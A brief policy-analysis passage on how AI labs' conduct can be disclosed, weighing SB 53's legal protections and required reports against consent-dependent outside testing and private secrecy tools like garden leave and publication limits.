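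SB 53's protections and required reports are the most reliable tools for disclosing a lab's conduct without revealing its know-how, and both are backed by law. Tests by rivals and evaluators need the lab's consent, which it can withdraw when the results become embarrassing. Private tools, such as garden leave, need-to-know groups and limits on papers, mainly keep secrets in. A lab could adopt them while also publishing its safety results and giving its critics real protection, but nothing in a competitive market obliges it to do both.
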